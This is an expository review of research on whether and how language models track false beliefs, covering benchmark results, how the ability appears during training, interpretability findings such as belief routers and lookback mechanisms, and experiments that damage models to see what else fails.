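The researchers used 12 stories, each in 16 versions. In one story, David puts some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. The versions vary in whether David sees the move, which location the text mentions first, and which it mentions last. The final sentence gives either where David "thinks" the wine is or where he "goes to get" it. The story stops just before the last word, and the researchers compare the model's probabilities for "garage" and "fridge." A model that always chose the location mentioned first, or always chose the one mentioned last,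 would score only 50%.

The models were right 56.4% of the time on average, and the best ones 74.5%. The 613 people who each completed one passage were right about 83% of the time. Only 14 of the 41 models reliably responded to whether David had seen the move. Accuracy was about eight percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in a model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. But the relationship was loose. The best models had 13 billion parameters, and some less accurate ones had more than twice as many.

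Both people and models were more likely to choose the old location when the sentence said "thinks." This fits ordinary usage. Someone who knows that the wine is in the fridge would usually say that David "knows" it is there, so "thinks" suggests that he may be wrong. The size of this bias in people was near the middle of the models' range, so people could in principle have learned it from language alone.

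By contrast, whether David saw the move affected people's answers more than it affected any model's. For all 41 models, it also helped explain people's answers after Trott and colleagues accounted for the model's probabilities. The best model's probabilities explained 26% of the variation in people's answers between passages.

The patterns these models learned from text account for only part of people's sensitivity to others' beliefs. The rest could still come from language, since larger models did better and Trott and colleagues didn't test any closed frontier models. Testing those models wouldn't settle the question, because they receive a lot of training beyond predicting text.

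### Following models through training

Ai2, a research institute, publishes copies of its OLMo 2 models from many points in their training, so researchers can see when each ability appears. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found that the 7-billion-parameter model scored over 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens of training text, but needed at least 300 billion to score consistently above chance on false-belief tests.

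Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used the same stories as Trott and colleagues to compare OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family of open models. They found that a model needed both size and a lot of training text to improve beyond chance. Pythia was trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with 4 to 5 trillion for OLMo 2. The Pythia models stayed at chance, including one with 12 billion parameters. So did the smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, despite its much longer training. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, late in pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text.

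Accuracy on false beliefs can be misleading, however. If a model simply becomes more likely to name the old location, it will do better when David missed the move and worse when he saw it, without tracking what he believes. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report accuracy at the end of pretraining, from which we can calculate how often each OLMo 2 model favored the old location:

| Parameters | "Thinks," missed the move | "Thinks," saw the move | "Goes to get," missed the move | "Goes to get," saw the move |
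| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

In sentences with "thinks," the 13-billion-parameter model was right about 94% of false beliefs. But it also favored the old location 81% of the time when the character had watched the move, so most of that success came from a bias toward that location. Sentences with "goes to get" provide better evidence of belief tracking. The model was right about only 54% of false beliefs in these sentences, but its preference for the old location differed by 44 percentage points depending on whether the character had seen the move. That difference was 2 points in the smallest model and 58 in the largest, so sensitivity to beliefs increased with size.

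Models then go through post-training, in which developers train them on examples of good answers and preferences between answers. Rivière and colleagues found that this helped the 13-billion-parameter model most when David had missed the move and the sentence said "goes to get." This case is the best test of modeling minds, because neither the wine's real location nor the word "thinks" points to the right answer. Post-training barely changed the results for sentences with "thinks," including the poor results when David's belief was true.

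Across 17 models, Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that training to follow instructions improved performance in the most diagnostic case, while training to reason step by step worsened it. However, they measured only the probability of the next word, so the reasoning models could not reason before answering.

### Plain facts before false beliefs

Rivière and colleagues also tested whether the 13-billion model had a situation model, a representation of the plain facts of a described scene. They asked it where the object was at the start and at the end, who first placed it, and who moved it. Accuracy on the two locations and on who moved the object generally improved earlier than accuracy on false beliefs, and ended up higher.

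The remaining question was who had put the object in its first location. Surprisingly, the model consistently favored the character who moved it later. Rewording the questions to make them more alike didn't remove this bias. In the wine story, this would mean naming Marta instead of David, even though the model tracked David's beliefs best.

The model also made mistakes about what Marta believes. She moved the wine herself, so she always knows where it is. But when the sentence said she "thinks" the wine is somewhere, the model on average gave the old location a higher probability. It also leaned further toward the old location when *David* had missed the move. In Rivière and colleagues' statistical analysis, the word "thinks" changed the odds by a factor of about nine, and David's false belief changed them by a factor of about two and a half.

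One explanation is that the model had learned to recognize stories in which somebody is wrong, without reliably tracking who. This would often give the right answer about David, since standard false-belief tasks ask about the mistaken character, but it would give the wrong answer about Marta.

Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study in which Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty estimated how much different documents influenced Olmo 3's answers. Literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads had an unusually large influence on its answers to a test of everyday social reasoning. Its knowledge of social science depended more on expository writing, as did its knowledge of science and technology. The social reasoning test covers emotions and intentions as well as beliefs, so the study doesn't show which texts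 teach a model to track false beliefs.

### What does the order of learning show?

The order of learning suggests that a model can learn to track the world without yet learning to track false beliefs. Partway through training, the 13-billion-parameter model could report where things were but not where a mistaken character would look for them. Neither study found a model that learned to track false beliefs first. The partly trained model doesn't show that belief tracking can be removed without harming other abilities, because it had also learned less about everything else than the finished model had.

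Belief tracking might develop later because it is built on the situation model. To predict where David will look, a model can use where the wine was, where it went and whether David was there. If belief tracking works this way, damage to the situation model should also damage belief tracking, but damage to belief tracking could leave the situation model intact.

Alternatively, questions about false beliefs may simply be harder. A model with a single, steadily improving ability would answer the easier questions first. Ordinary text also gives a model far more practice at saying where things are than at predicting what a mistaken person will do. Under this explanation, the two abilities could share all of their underlying mechanisms or none of them.

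The way researchers test a model can also make an ability seem to emerge later than it did. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller* (2024) notes that a model may fail because of the demands of a test rather than because it lacks the ability. Rivière and colleagues reduced those demands by reading probabilities directly instead of asking the model to explain its answer. But the model still has to favor the object's old location over the new one it was just given, so its answers might not reveal an early ability to track beliefs.

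The model's confusion about who did what is evidence that it doesn't first get all the facts right and then work out beliefs from them. But it isn't strong evidence against belief tracking depending on *some* of those facts. David's belief depends on where the wine was and whether he saw it being moved, and a model could know both without remembering who put the wine in the garage.

Comparing a language model's answers within each story could help test whether belief tracking relies on the situation model. If it does, a language model that gets the wine's starting place wrong should usually also be wrong about where David will look. But difficult wording could cause both mistakes, so distinguishing the explanations would require disabling parts of the language model.

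### Do the tests reward shortcuts?

A model can learn the usual answer to a familiar kind of story without working out what anyone believes. Hu and colleagues warn that closed models can also improve through "training away," in which developers keep updating a model on new test items. This makes the model look more sophisticated without changing its underlying computations.

Hu and colleagues caution that trick versions of theory-of-mind tests may also measure general reasoning ability. In one version, for example, the model has to notice that a bag is transparent and realize why this matters, which takes more than theory of mind. Failing such a test therefore doesn't show that a model can't attribute beliefs.

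Another objection is that these benchmarks test what a model says and not what it does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes literal theory of mind, which is predicting mental states in words, from functional theory of mind, which is acting on those predictions. We usually expect a person who says that Sally will look in the basket to act accordingly. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a 2025 argument that benchmarks rely on a self-consistency that language models lack. Matthew Riemer and colleagues found in 2025 that models did much worse when they had to apply theory of mind in a repeated game. Slater and colleagues' results suggest that this gap has narrowed in at least one newer model, since GPT-5 did about as well at producing false beliefs as at answering questions about them.

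*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a game to test how models use beliefs about others and about themselves. The player, a teammate and some opponents see objects go into containers, and they sometimes leave the room. At the end, someone has to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns their team a point. Before that, the player can tell someone the contents or ask someone for them, which loses half a point, or pass, which loses nothing. The best strategy is to tell a teammate only if the teammate is wrong or doesn't know, and to ask only if the player's own information may be out of date.

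Ackerman tested 28 models on 26 scenarios, ten times each, and compared them with ten people. When models had to act without first reasoning in writing, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent models matched people at judging what others knew or believed, but none did notably better than chance at judging whether they themselves might be ignorant. People did well at both. When models could reason in writing first, the best ones were nearly perfect at everything.

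The recent models seem to succeed with other characters by tracking what those characters know and believe, rather than by responding to superficial features of the scenarios. Their performance got worse when a character's knowledge or beliefs changed more often, as we would expect if they were tracking those changes, but adding irrelevant events made little consistent difference.

The failure on self-knowledge could come from overlooking unreported events rather than from a problem with modeling oneself. When a teammate has a false belief, the scenario describes the move that the teammate missed. When the player may be out of date, the scenario says only that the player left while others stayed in the room, so the player has to realize that someone *could* have moved the object. A model might handle reported events well for any character but not consider unreported ones. Testing models on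 a teammate who may have missed an unreported move would show whether their difficulty is specific to modeling themselves.

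## How do language models keep a belief apart from the facts?

The open models studied so far seem to store a character's beliefs in much the same way as they store the facts, and to select one or the other depending on the question. When researchers disabled the selection of beliefs in two small models, the models reported the facts instead. Related evidence suggests that some of the same machinery also handles paintings, photographs, past events and hypothetical cases, but none of the experiments tested whether models can still handle these when the selection of beliefs is disabled.

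### Reading and steering a character's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) searched for beliefs inside Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. They used stories from BigToM, a collection of short false-belief tests. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. After each story, the researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." They trained probes on the activations of single attention heads to tell whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

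A probe on the best head for the facts was right 98% of the time, and probes on many other heads came close. Most heads carried no usable information about what Noor believed, but a probe on the best one, in a middle layer, was right 78% of the time. Its accuracy was 76% when Noor missed the swap and 81% when she saw it. A probe that read only the facts would have been wrong about her belief whenever she missed the swap.

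Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, found a similar pattern in 12 models from the Pythia and Llama 2 families. Probes could usually read the facts from the first layers but could read the character's belief well only from the middle layers. They read beliefs more accurately in larger models and in models with further training on instructions. The probes did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the labels, so they weren't flexible enough to fit just anything. Changing the prompt without changing the right answer made beliefs harder to read, while the facts remained fairly stable, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, also found attention heads that distinguish perspectives in multimodal models, which handle more than text.

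To test whether models use this information, Zhu and colleagues changed the activations of selected heads while the model answered questions. Pushing the heads toward "Noor believes this" had almost no effect. Pushing them toward "Noor believes this, but it is false" changed the percentage of correct answers considerably:

| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions of a story right |
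| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 95 → 85 | 33 → 66 | 31 → 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 → 63 | 47 → 74 | 37 → 38 |

Weakening only the signal for the facts also raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on false beliefs, from 33% to 49%. This suggests that the model already had some information about Noor's belief, but the facts tended to override it. Despite its improvement, DeepSeek-7B answered both versions of a story correctly no more often than before, so it was hardly better at taking into account whether the character had seen the change.

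The direction that improved Mistral-7B's answers about beliefs also raised its accuracy at predicting what mistaken characters would do, but only from 30% to 40%. Its score on a broad test of knowledge barely changed. This is weak evidence about what would happen if belief attribution were disabled, because the researchers only strengthened it.

Steering can also change more than its target. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) used a related method to raise the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, another small model, from 32.5% to 46.7% on BigToM questions about beliefs. Using probes for 45 kinds of mental activity, they found that steering increased activity associated with perceiving emotions and reduced activity associated with questioning. They conclude that emotional understanding mediates the improvement, but the emotional changes could be a side effect. Either way, a direction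 that improves belief attribution may not be specific to it.

### How a model works out what Bob believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model gets from a story to an answer about a character's belief. In their example, Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer. Then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. The prompt asks, "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, appears to answer in five steps:

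1. It marks Bob as the first character, the bottle as the first object and beer as the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee get marks for second place.
2. At the word "beer," it stores copies of the marks for Bob and the bottle next to the mark for beer, which ties the three together.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it copies their marks to the last token of the prompt, where it will produce the answer.
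4. Attention at the last token matches those marks with the copies stored at "beer" and retrieves the mark for "first drink."
5. In later layers, attention uses "first drink" to find the word "beer" and retrieves the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call the last two steps lookbacks, because the model stores information at an earlier token and retrieves it when a question requires it. This is a sensible way to process a story, since the question comes after it.

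If the model follows these five steps, the last token should hold only "first drink" for a while, and not "beer." To test this, the researchers asked the model about Carla's cup in the original story, where the answer is "coffee." They then gave it a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the model should retrieve "first drink" and then "tea."

The researchers copied the last token's activations from the second story into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer." That answer is wrong in both stories, but we would expect it if the model had received the instruction to find the first drink and followed it in the first story.

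The model uses another lookback to account for what the characters can see. If Bob can't see what Carla is doing, the correct answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown." If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer becomes "coffee." The model seems to create a mark at the sentence about visibility and copy it to the tokens that follow. It then uses the copy to retrieve information from that sentence, probably Carla's mark, which lets it answer a question about Bob based on what Carla did.

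The researchers again swapped activations, this time between a story in which Bob can see Carla and one in which he can't. Swapping activations at the visibility sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and swapping them at the question changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, only making both swaps together changed the answer. This fits a process in which the two copies have to match. But because each story had only two characters, the researchers couldn't establish exactly what the model retrieves.

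The Bob and Carla stories are easier than a false-belief task because Bob never has a false belief. He is right about the bottle and either right or ignorant about the cup. The prompt also included the rule that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe. The researchers did find evidence of the same mechanism in BigToM stories, which include false beliefs, and in two other models.

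Most of this mechanism isn't specific to beliefs. Earlier studies found similar marks in entity tracking, the task of following objects and their changing properties through a text. To remember that a cup is blue and a bowl is green, a model has to tie each color to the right object. In Bob's story, it also has to tie the character to the drink. Damaging those marks should therefore disrupt answers about both facts and beliefs. The visibility lookback is a better candidate for a step that deals only with minds.

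### Anna's blue cup

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026), Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han studied how a model handles a belief that conflicts with a fact about the same object. They gave models passages such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and had them complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is." They varied the order of the two statements, so a model could not succeed by always repeating the last color.

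The researchers first looked for where a model holds the color. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a small set of directions in the activations while leaving the model unchanged. Suppose one passage says Anna believes the cup is blue, and another says she believes it is green. The search looks for directions such that copying the activations along them from the second passage into the first changes the answer from "blue" to "green."

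Researchers trained a set of directions on questions about beliefs and used it on questions about reality, and also did the reverse. The set kept 87% to 95% of its original effect, depending on the model, whereas random directions had almost none. It also worked when the researchers replaced colors with materials. They call this set the value slot, and it holds "blue" or "red" in the same format whether the color is what someone believes or what is true.

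The model records more about a color than the value slot contains. A probe at the same tokens identified with 100% accuracy whether the color came from the statement about Anna's belief or the one about reality, but that information lay outside the directions that controlled the answer.

At the end of the question, the models select whether to report the belief or reality. The researchers showed this by taking a small part of the activations from a passage about someone's belief concerning a different object, such as a green hat, and inserting it at the end of "The cup is," which the models usually complete with the real color, red. The answer changed every time to "blue," the cup's color according to the character's belief. It should have changed to "green" if the inserted part carried a color rather than an instruction to report the belief.

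They call this part the belief router. A separate reality router changes answers from Anna's belief to the real color. The table shows how much of their effect the value slot and the routers kept when the researchers used them for the other kind of question:

| Model | Value slot | Routers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | at most 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 | at most 0.01 |

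So the model uses the same format for both colors but a different direction to select each one. In the ledger example from the start, the clerk would write both columns the same way and pick one only when someone asks.

Models can also infer a belief that the text never states. For example, if Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna, the model has to infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue. Changing which painter Carol saw flipped Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief outright, adding a sentence about what someone saw didn't change the model's answer. In models without instruction training, directions trained on stated beliefs kept 74% to 97% of their effect when applied to inferred ones, and the reverse was similar. The models therefore seem to arrive at the two kinds of belief differently but store them in much the same place.

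Beliefs about beliefs may work in a similar way. In one model, directions trained on what Anna thinks kept 90% of their effect on questions about what Anna thinks Ben thinks. In another, the nested belief had its own router. Neither result has been replicated in other models in that study, so both are preliminary.

### What happens without the belief router?

Inserting activations shows that a part *can* control an answer, but the model might not normally use that part. The researchers therefore also removed each router during ordinary runs by projecting it out, which means setting the activations to zero along its directions. The table gives accuracy before and after removing the router that matches the question:

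| Model | What Anna thinks | What is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-7B | 95.6% → 0.0% | 100% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% → 0% | 77% → 2% |

In OLMo-2-7B, removing random directions or the router for the wrong position changed the results by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that the model normally uses the routers. The study doesn't separately report the model's accuracy about reality without the belief router, but the controls and the insertion results suggest that it would have been accurate.

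Without the belief router, the model tended to answer questions about Anna's belief with the real color. The patient WBA made the same kind of mistake when he answered from his own knowledge. This result also fits Alan Leslie's idea that people need to suppress a default answer to report a false belief, since these models usually gave the real color when a question mentioned neither Anna nor reality. But the model also relied on a reality router to report the facts. Without it, the model tended to give Anna's belief even when the question asked for the facts.

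The information about Anna's belief is still in the model after the router is removed. The removal takes effect at the end of the question, and a change at a later token can't alter what the model computed at an earlier one, such as "blue." The model can't select the information in the usual way, but another part of the model might still use it, or further training might create another way to reach it.

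The experiment is also narrow in other ways:

- It used short passages with fixed templates and a few colors.
- The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the results for the smallest Qwen model varied with the choice of passages.
- The researchers didn't measure perplexity or performance on any broad benchmark after the removal.
- They asked what Anna *thinks*, never what she would do.

The last point matters because models often do much better when a sentence contains "thinks" than when they must predict where a mistaken character will go. A model that can't complete "Anna thinks the cup is" might still predict that she will tell a customer it is blue, or it might fail at both.

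A related experiment shows that changing the fact a model reports doesn't always change what it infers from that fact. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Changing one set of directions always changed the color the model reported but never changed the recipient it named. Changing another set always changed the recipient but changed the reported color only 32% of the time. The separation was weaker in a second model. The experiment didn't test beliefs, but it shows why we can't assume that removing a model's report of a belief would also remove the reasoning that depends on it.

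### Paintings, yesterday and other unreal cups

A cup that is red now could be green in someone's belief or in a painting, could have been blue yesterday, and could have been brown today if things had gone differently. Steele and colleagues tested whether models have a separate mechanism for each of these contexts, using three models of about 3 billion parameters each.

They trained a set of directions to control which color a model gave for one kind of context, such as a hypothetical case. They then used those directions, unchanged, on beliefs, paintings and the past. Since even random directions changed some answers, the researchers calculated a transfer index:

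(effect on the other context − random effect) / (effect on the original context − random effect).

An index of 0 means the directions did no better than random ones, and 1 means they worked as well in other contexts as in the one they came from. In Qwen2.5-3B, the trained directions changed every answer in the original context and about 83% in the others, compared with roughly 37% for random directions, so the index is (0.83 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.73. It was 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. The researchers had set 0.7 beforehand as the threshold for shared machinery, so Falcon3-3B only just qualifies.

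Directions trained on the past also controlled statements about the future, which weren't in the original set. Directions trained on paintings transferred somewhat less well than the others. Belief was no more separate from hypotheticals than other kinds of context were from one another.

However, the shared machinery has some structure that distinguishes between contexts, such as beliefs and paintings. Probes that identified one context transferred much better to similar contexts (89% to 92%) than to dissimilar ones (53% to 76%). Beliefs grouped with reported speech, statements about yesterday with other statements about the past, and paintings with films and dreams.

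Even the way a model infers an unstated belief may be partly general. In Qwen2.5-14B, directions trained on beliefs that the model had to infer from what a character saw also gave almost complete control over the colors it had to infer for paintings. This suggests that the results of both kinds of inference end up in a similar form. It doesn't show that the model reaches them by the same steps, since a painting can't see anything.

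The comparison with the belief router is limited because the three models that provided the main evidence for sharing also failed the earlier test of who saw which painter. At least one of them did much better after seeing a few examples, so part of that failure came from how the researchers asked. Still, these small models mostly show how a network handles *stated* beliefs, and a larger model that reliably infers beliefs might have more specialized machinery.

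### Beliefs and photographs in the same attention heads

Patients who failed a task about beliefs also failed one about photographs, but they could have failed both for several reasons. In a language model, researchers can check whether the same components affect answers about beliefs and answers about photographs.

In the undergraduate thesis *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using matched prompts that varied the agent's belief, the state of the world and the correct answer. A group of attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether an initial representation differed from the current state of the world. These heads affected the model's answers whether the outdated representation was a belief or a photograph. A different group, in later layers, retrieved the word for the answer.

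Sahin concludes that the model reuses a general mechanism for detecting when a representation no longer matches reality. This would explain the result better than a mechanism for reasoning only about minds, or memorized false-belief stories, which wouldn't help with photographs. In the human brain, by contrast, part of the right temporo-parietal junction responds more to beliefs than to photographs.

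There are two reasons for caution. First, the heads may only be comparing what was true with what is true now, so false signs would be a better test than photographs. Second, two abilities can use different directions within the same heads, much as tasks shared neurons in Saha and colleagues' small networks. Disabling a whole head could therefore impair reasoning about both beliefs and photographs, even if a more precise intervention could impair only one.

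### Can belief be separable without having its own machinery?

These results seem to conflict. One set of directions controls answers about belief and has little effect on answers about reality. But directions trained on other non-actual contexts also control answers about belief, and the same attention heads matter for both beliefs and photographs.

The simplest explanation is that models mainly separate reality from everything else. Steele and colleagues argue that this makes their two findings compatible. Non-actual contexts share machinery, but each is separate from reality. The researchers found the belief router by comparing questions about belief with questions about reality. That test would not distinguish directions that meant "report Anna's belief" from directions that meant "don't report the real color."

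The two possibilities make different predictions about what a model can still do after losing the belief router:

| Question | If the router is specific to beliefs | If it serves all non-actual contexts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What color does Anna think the cup is? | Fails | Fails |
| What color is it really? | Works | Works |
| What color is it in the painting? | Works | Fails |
| What color was it yesterday? | Works | Fails |
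| What color would it be if Ben had painted it? | Works | Fails |

The removal experiment tested only belief and reality, for which the predictions are the same. Neither paper by Steele's team reports removing the belief router and then asking about fiction, the past or hypothetical cases. Sahin's comparison with photographs doesn't test this either, because it concerns attention heads in the middle of the network rather than the router.

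Some evidence suggests that a more precise removal might be possible. When a text says what Alice *used to* believe, the model seems to use a different router than for what she believes now. In two model families, the router for past beliefs had no effect on questions about present beliefs, and vice versa. But training directions to distinguish past from present beliefs will tend to find whatever differs between the two, even if the rest of the machinery is the same. Steele and colleagues accept a version of this limitation and leave open whether the routers for two different non-actual contexts, such as a belief and a painting, are separate.

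The step that works out what a character could see may be easier to target. Disabling it might leave a model able to repeat a belief the text states but unable to infer one from a story. Prakash and colleagues found the layers where this information moves, but they didn't disable the step and test what else the model lost.

Whether a model can lose the ability to track beliefs without losing other abilities depends heavily on what else uses the router. If only beliefs depend on it, a model could lose it and still answer questions about everything else. If every context that differs from the present facts depends on it, the model would also have trouble with what was true yesterday and what would happen if something changed. A model needs to handle both to predict machines and materials as well as people.

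## What else fails when belief reasoning is damaged in a language model?

After researchers removed the belief router from small models, they tested only simple questions about beliefs and facts. Other teams have damaged language models in different ways and tested a much wider range of abilities. The models that got worse at reasoning about beliefs often also got worse at tracking plain facts in a text. The most selective damage so far lowered social reasoning scores about four times as much as scores on other tasks, including physical reasoning. But that damage was mild, and none of these teams removed belief reasoning completely while leaving a model's other abilities intact.

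### Changing one parameter in 100,000

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for a very small set of parameters that a model needs for belief reasoning. They gave the model stories about what someone believes, stopping before the last word, and measured its loss ℓ, which is high when the model gives the correct word a low probability. They then calculated how sensitive this loss was to each parameter θᵢ, averaged over n stories:

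sensitivity of θᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ)²

The fraction in brackets is the rate at which the loss on story j changes with the parameter. If the average is high, a small change to the parameter makes a large difference to the model's answers.

When Wu and colleagues changed the most sensitive parameters, belief scores fell, but perplexity also rose considerably. They suspected that their list included parameters the model needs for language in general, so they also measured sensitivity on ordinary web text and dropped from the list any parameter that ranked near the top there too. They set the remaining ones to the average value of the other parameters in the same part of the network.

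This changed between 0.0002% and 0.005% of the parameters, depending on the model. In Llama-3-8B it changed 0.003%, or at most about 240,000 of 8 billion. Changing the same share of parameters at random had almost no effect.

The researchers tested the models on Kosinski's false-belief tasks, which come with control versions in which the character's belief is true. In a story of this type, James leaves his keys in a drawer, and his wife Linda moves them to a cabinet while he is out. Llama-3-8B's scores on such stories were:

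| Version of the story | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| James doesn't know that Linda moved the keys | 48% | 20% |
| Linda tells James that she moved them | 73% | 50.5% |
| Linda leaves the keys in the drawer | 63% | 50.5% |
| James watches Linda move them | 23.5% | 25% |

The model also answered four kinds of questions about mislabeled bags. Its average score across all eight kinds of story fell from 61.7% to 49.0%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 6.14 to 7.46.

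Perplexity rose only slightly in some models but substantially in at least one, although Wu and colleagues call the changes marginal. Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity rose from 7.82 to 7.86, while its average score on the stories fell from 50.6% to 42.9%. Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose by about a fifth. Few words in a Wikipedia article depend on anyone's false belief, so losing belief reasoning alone is unlikely to cause such a large increase.

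The damage made most models significantly worse at repeating passages of up to 100 tokens word for word, particularly long passages. Most models also scored lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

The losses on MMLU were largest in subjects such as business ethics, moral scenarios and logical fallacies. Scores in global facts and high school mathematics fell less or rose. Wu and colleagues see the subjects with large losses as closer to theory of mind. They also suggest that the damage affected something like short-term memory and left long-term memory largely intact. That would also explain the copying errors, since a model can answer a question about a well-known fact from its training but has to refer back to a passage to copy it.

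### How the damage spreads through attention

An attention head computes a query and a key for each token to find the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. The query represents what to look for, and the key represents what the token offers. The head then compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and takes most of its information from the best matches.

This comparison would ignore word order if nothing in the queries and keys depended on position. Llama and many other models solve this with rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair. For a token at position p, pair number m rotates by the angle

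θ(p, m) = p × (1/50000)^(2m/d),

where d is the length of the query. Since queries and keys both rotate, how well they match depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Pairs with a high m rotate slowly, which may help them carry information over long distances.

In models with rotary encoding, a few of these pairs have much larger values than the rest. Wu and colleagues found that the parameters on their list were concentrated in the same pairs, so changing those parameters disrupted the values that contribute most to the match.

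The damage also weakened some heads' attention to the first token of the text. Many heads put their surplus attention on this token, which keeps that attention off irrelevant words. Where this pattern broke down, the average angle between the queries and the first token's key grew from 66.5° to 69.2°, which weakened the match and shifted some of the attention elsewhere. In layer 10, more than 30% of these patterns shifted. In one example, a head that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" attended to commas instead.

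The researchers found no such weak point in Jamba-1.5-Mini, which doesn't use rotary encoding. None of the settings they tried lowered its belief scores. With the setting they report, its average rose from 61.8% to 63.4%, and its perplexity fell from 7.77 to 7.67.

### Did the damage hit belief reasoning or reading?

*Mind Readers* (2025), a Stevens Institute of Technology press release about the work, describes the parameters as a small, specialized set of connections for social reasoning. The results fit better with damage to the ability to find the right information in a text, which belief reasoning depends on.

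The control stories are the best evidence that the damage extends beyond belief reasoning. Across the 14 models with rotary encoding in Wu and colleagues' results, scores fell by an average of about 9 percentage points on false beliefs and about 13 on the controls. Part of the difference comes from small models whose false-belief scores were already low and could not fall much further. But in 12 of the 14 models, scores fell even on the version in which Linda never moves the keys, which a model can get right just by remembering where the keys are.

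Some models improved on false-belief stories. The instruction-trained version of Llama-3-8B went from 87.5% to 96% on stories in which someone reads a misleading label on a closed bag. When the bag was open and the person could see inside, its score fell from 41% to 17%. The model may have just become more likely to repeat the label.

The way the researchers chose the parameters also makes damage to other abilities likely. They used the same cutoff for both lists. In Llama-3-8B, for example, they excluded a parameter if it was in the top 0.003% for ordinary text, but one just below that cutoff could stay on the list, even though it would still be more important for language than almost any other parameter in the model. Comparing belief stories with web text also doesn't exclude parameters the model needs for following *any* short story.

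Jamba is further evidence that the damaged parameters aren't belief reasoning itself. It has no rotary encoding, yet before any damage it scored about as well on the stories as Llama-3-8B, so a model can answer such questions without that encoding. However, Jamba also differs from the other models in its basic architecture. Since the method found nothing in it to damage, we can't tell from this experiment whether Jamba's belief reasoning is separable.

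The reported drop in belief scores is probably too large, because Wu and colleagues tried 25 cutoffs for each model and reported the one that lowered scores most. Random changes had no effect, which shows that the parameters matter but doesn't show what they do.

### A method from brain imaging

A closer comparison should make it easier to find components that handle beliefs in particular. In a method called functional localization, researchers apply the brain-imaging comparison of false-belief and false-photograph stories to language models:

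1. Give the model both kinds of story and record the activity of every unit, meaning each number in the output of each layer.
2. Rank the units by how much more active they are for beliefs than for photographs.
3. Set the most selective units to zero, usually the top 1%, and test the model again.
4. Do the same with other units, to check that the effect doesn't come from disabling 1% of the model.

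An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in total, so the top 1% is about 1,310 units.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, first used the method to find units that respond more to sentences than to strings of invented words. In the 10 models they tested, disabling just 0.125% of a model's units, chosen this way, clearly reduced language performance on average, while disabling random units had very little effect. With 1% disabled, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool."

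The results for beliefs were much less consistent. Disabling the belief-selective units in 10 models specifically impaired performance on false-belief questions in only four. Mistral-7B-Instruct was one of these, but in Phi-3.5-mini, disabling the selected units had no more effect than disabling random ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the units using only one belief test, with ten stories of each kind. That is enough to find the relevant region in a person's brain, but may not be for a language model. Selecting the top 1% of 131,072 units always produces a set of units, even if none of them has anything to do with beliefs.

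Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the experiment with 11 language models and three belief tests. Disabling the belief-selective units did not lower scores significantly more than disabling random units or the least active ones. Disabling units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic lowered scores on all three belief tests more than disabling the belief-selective units did.

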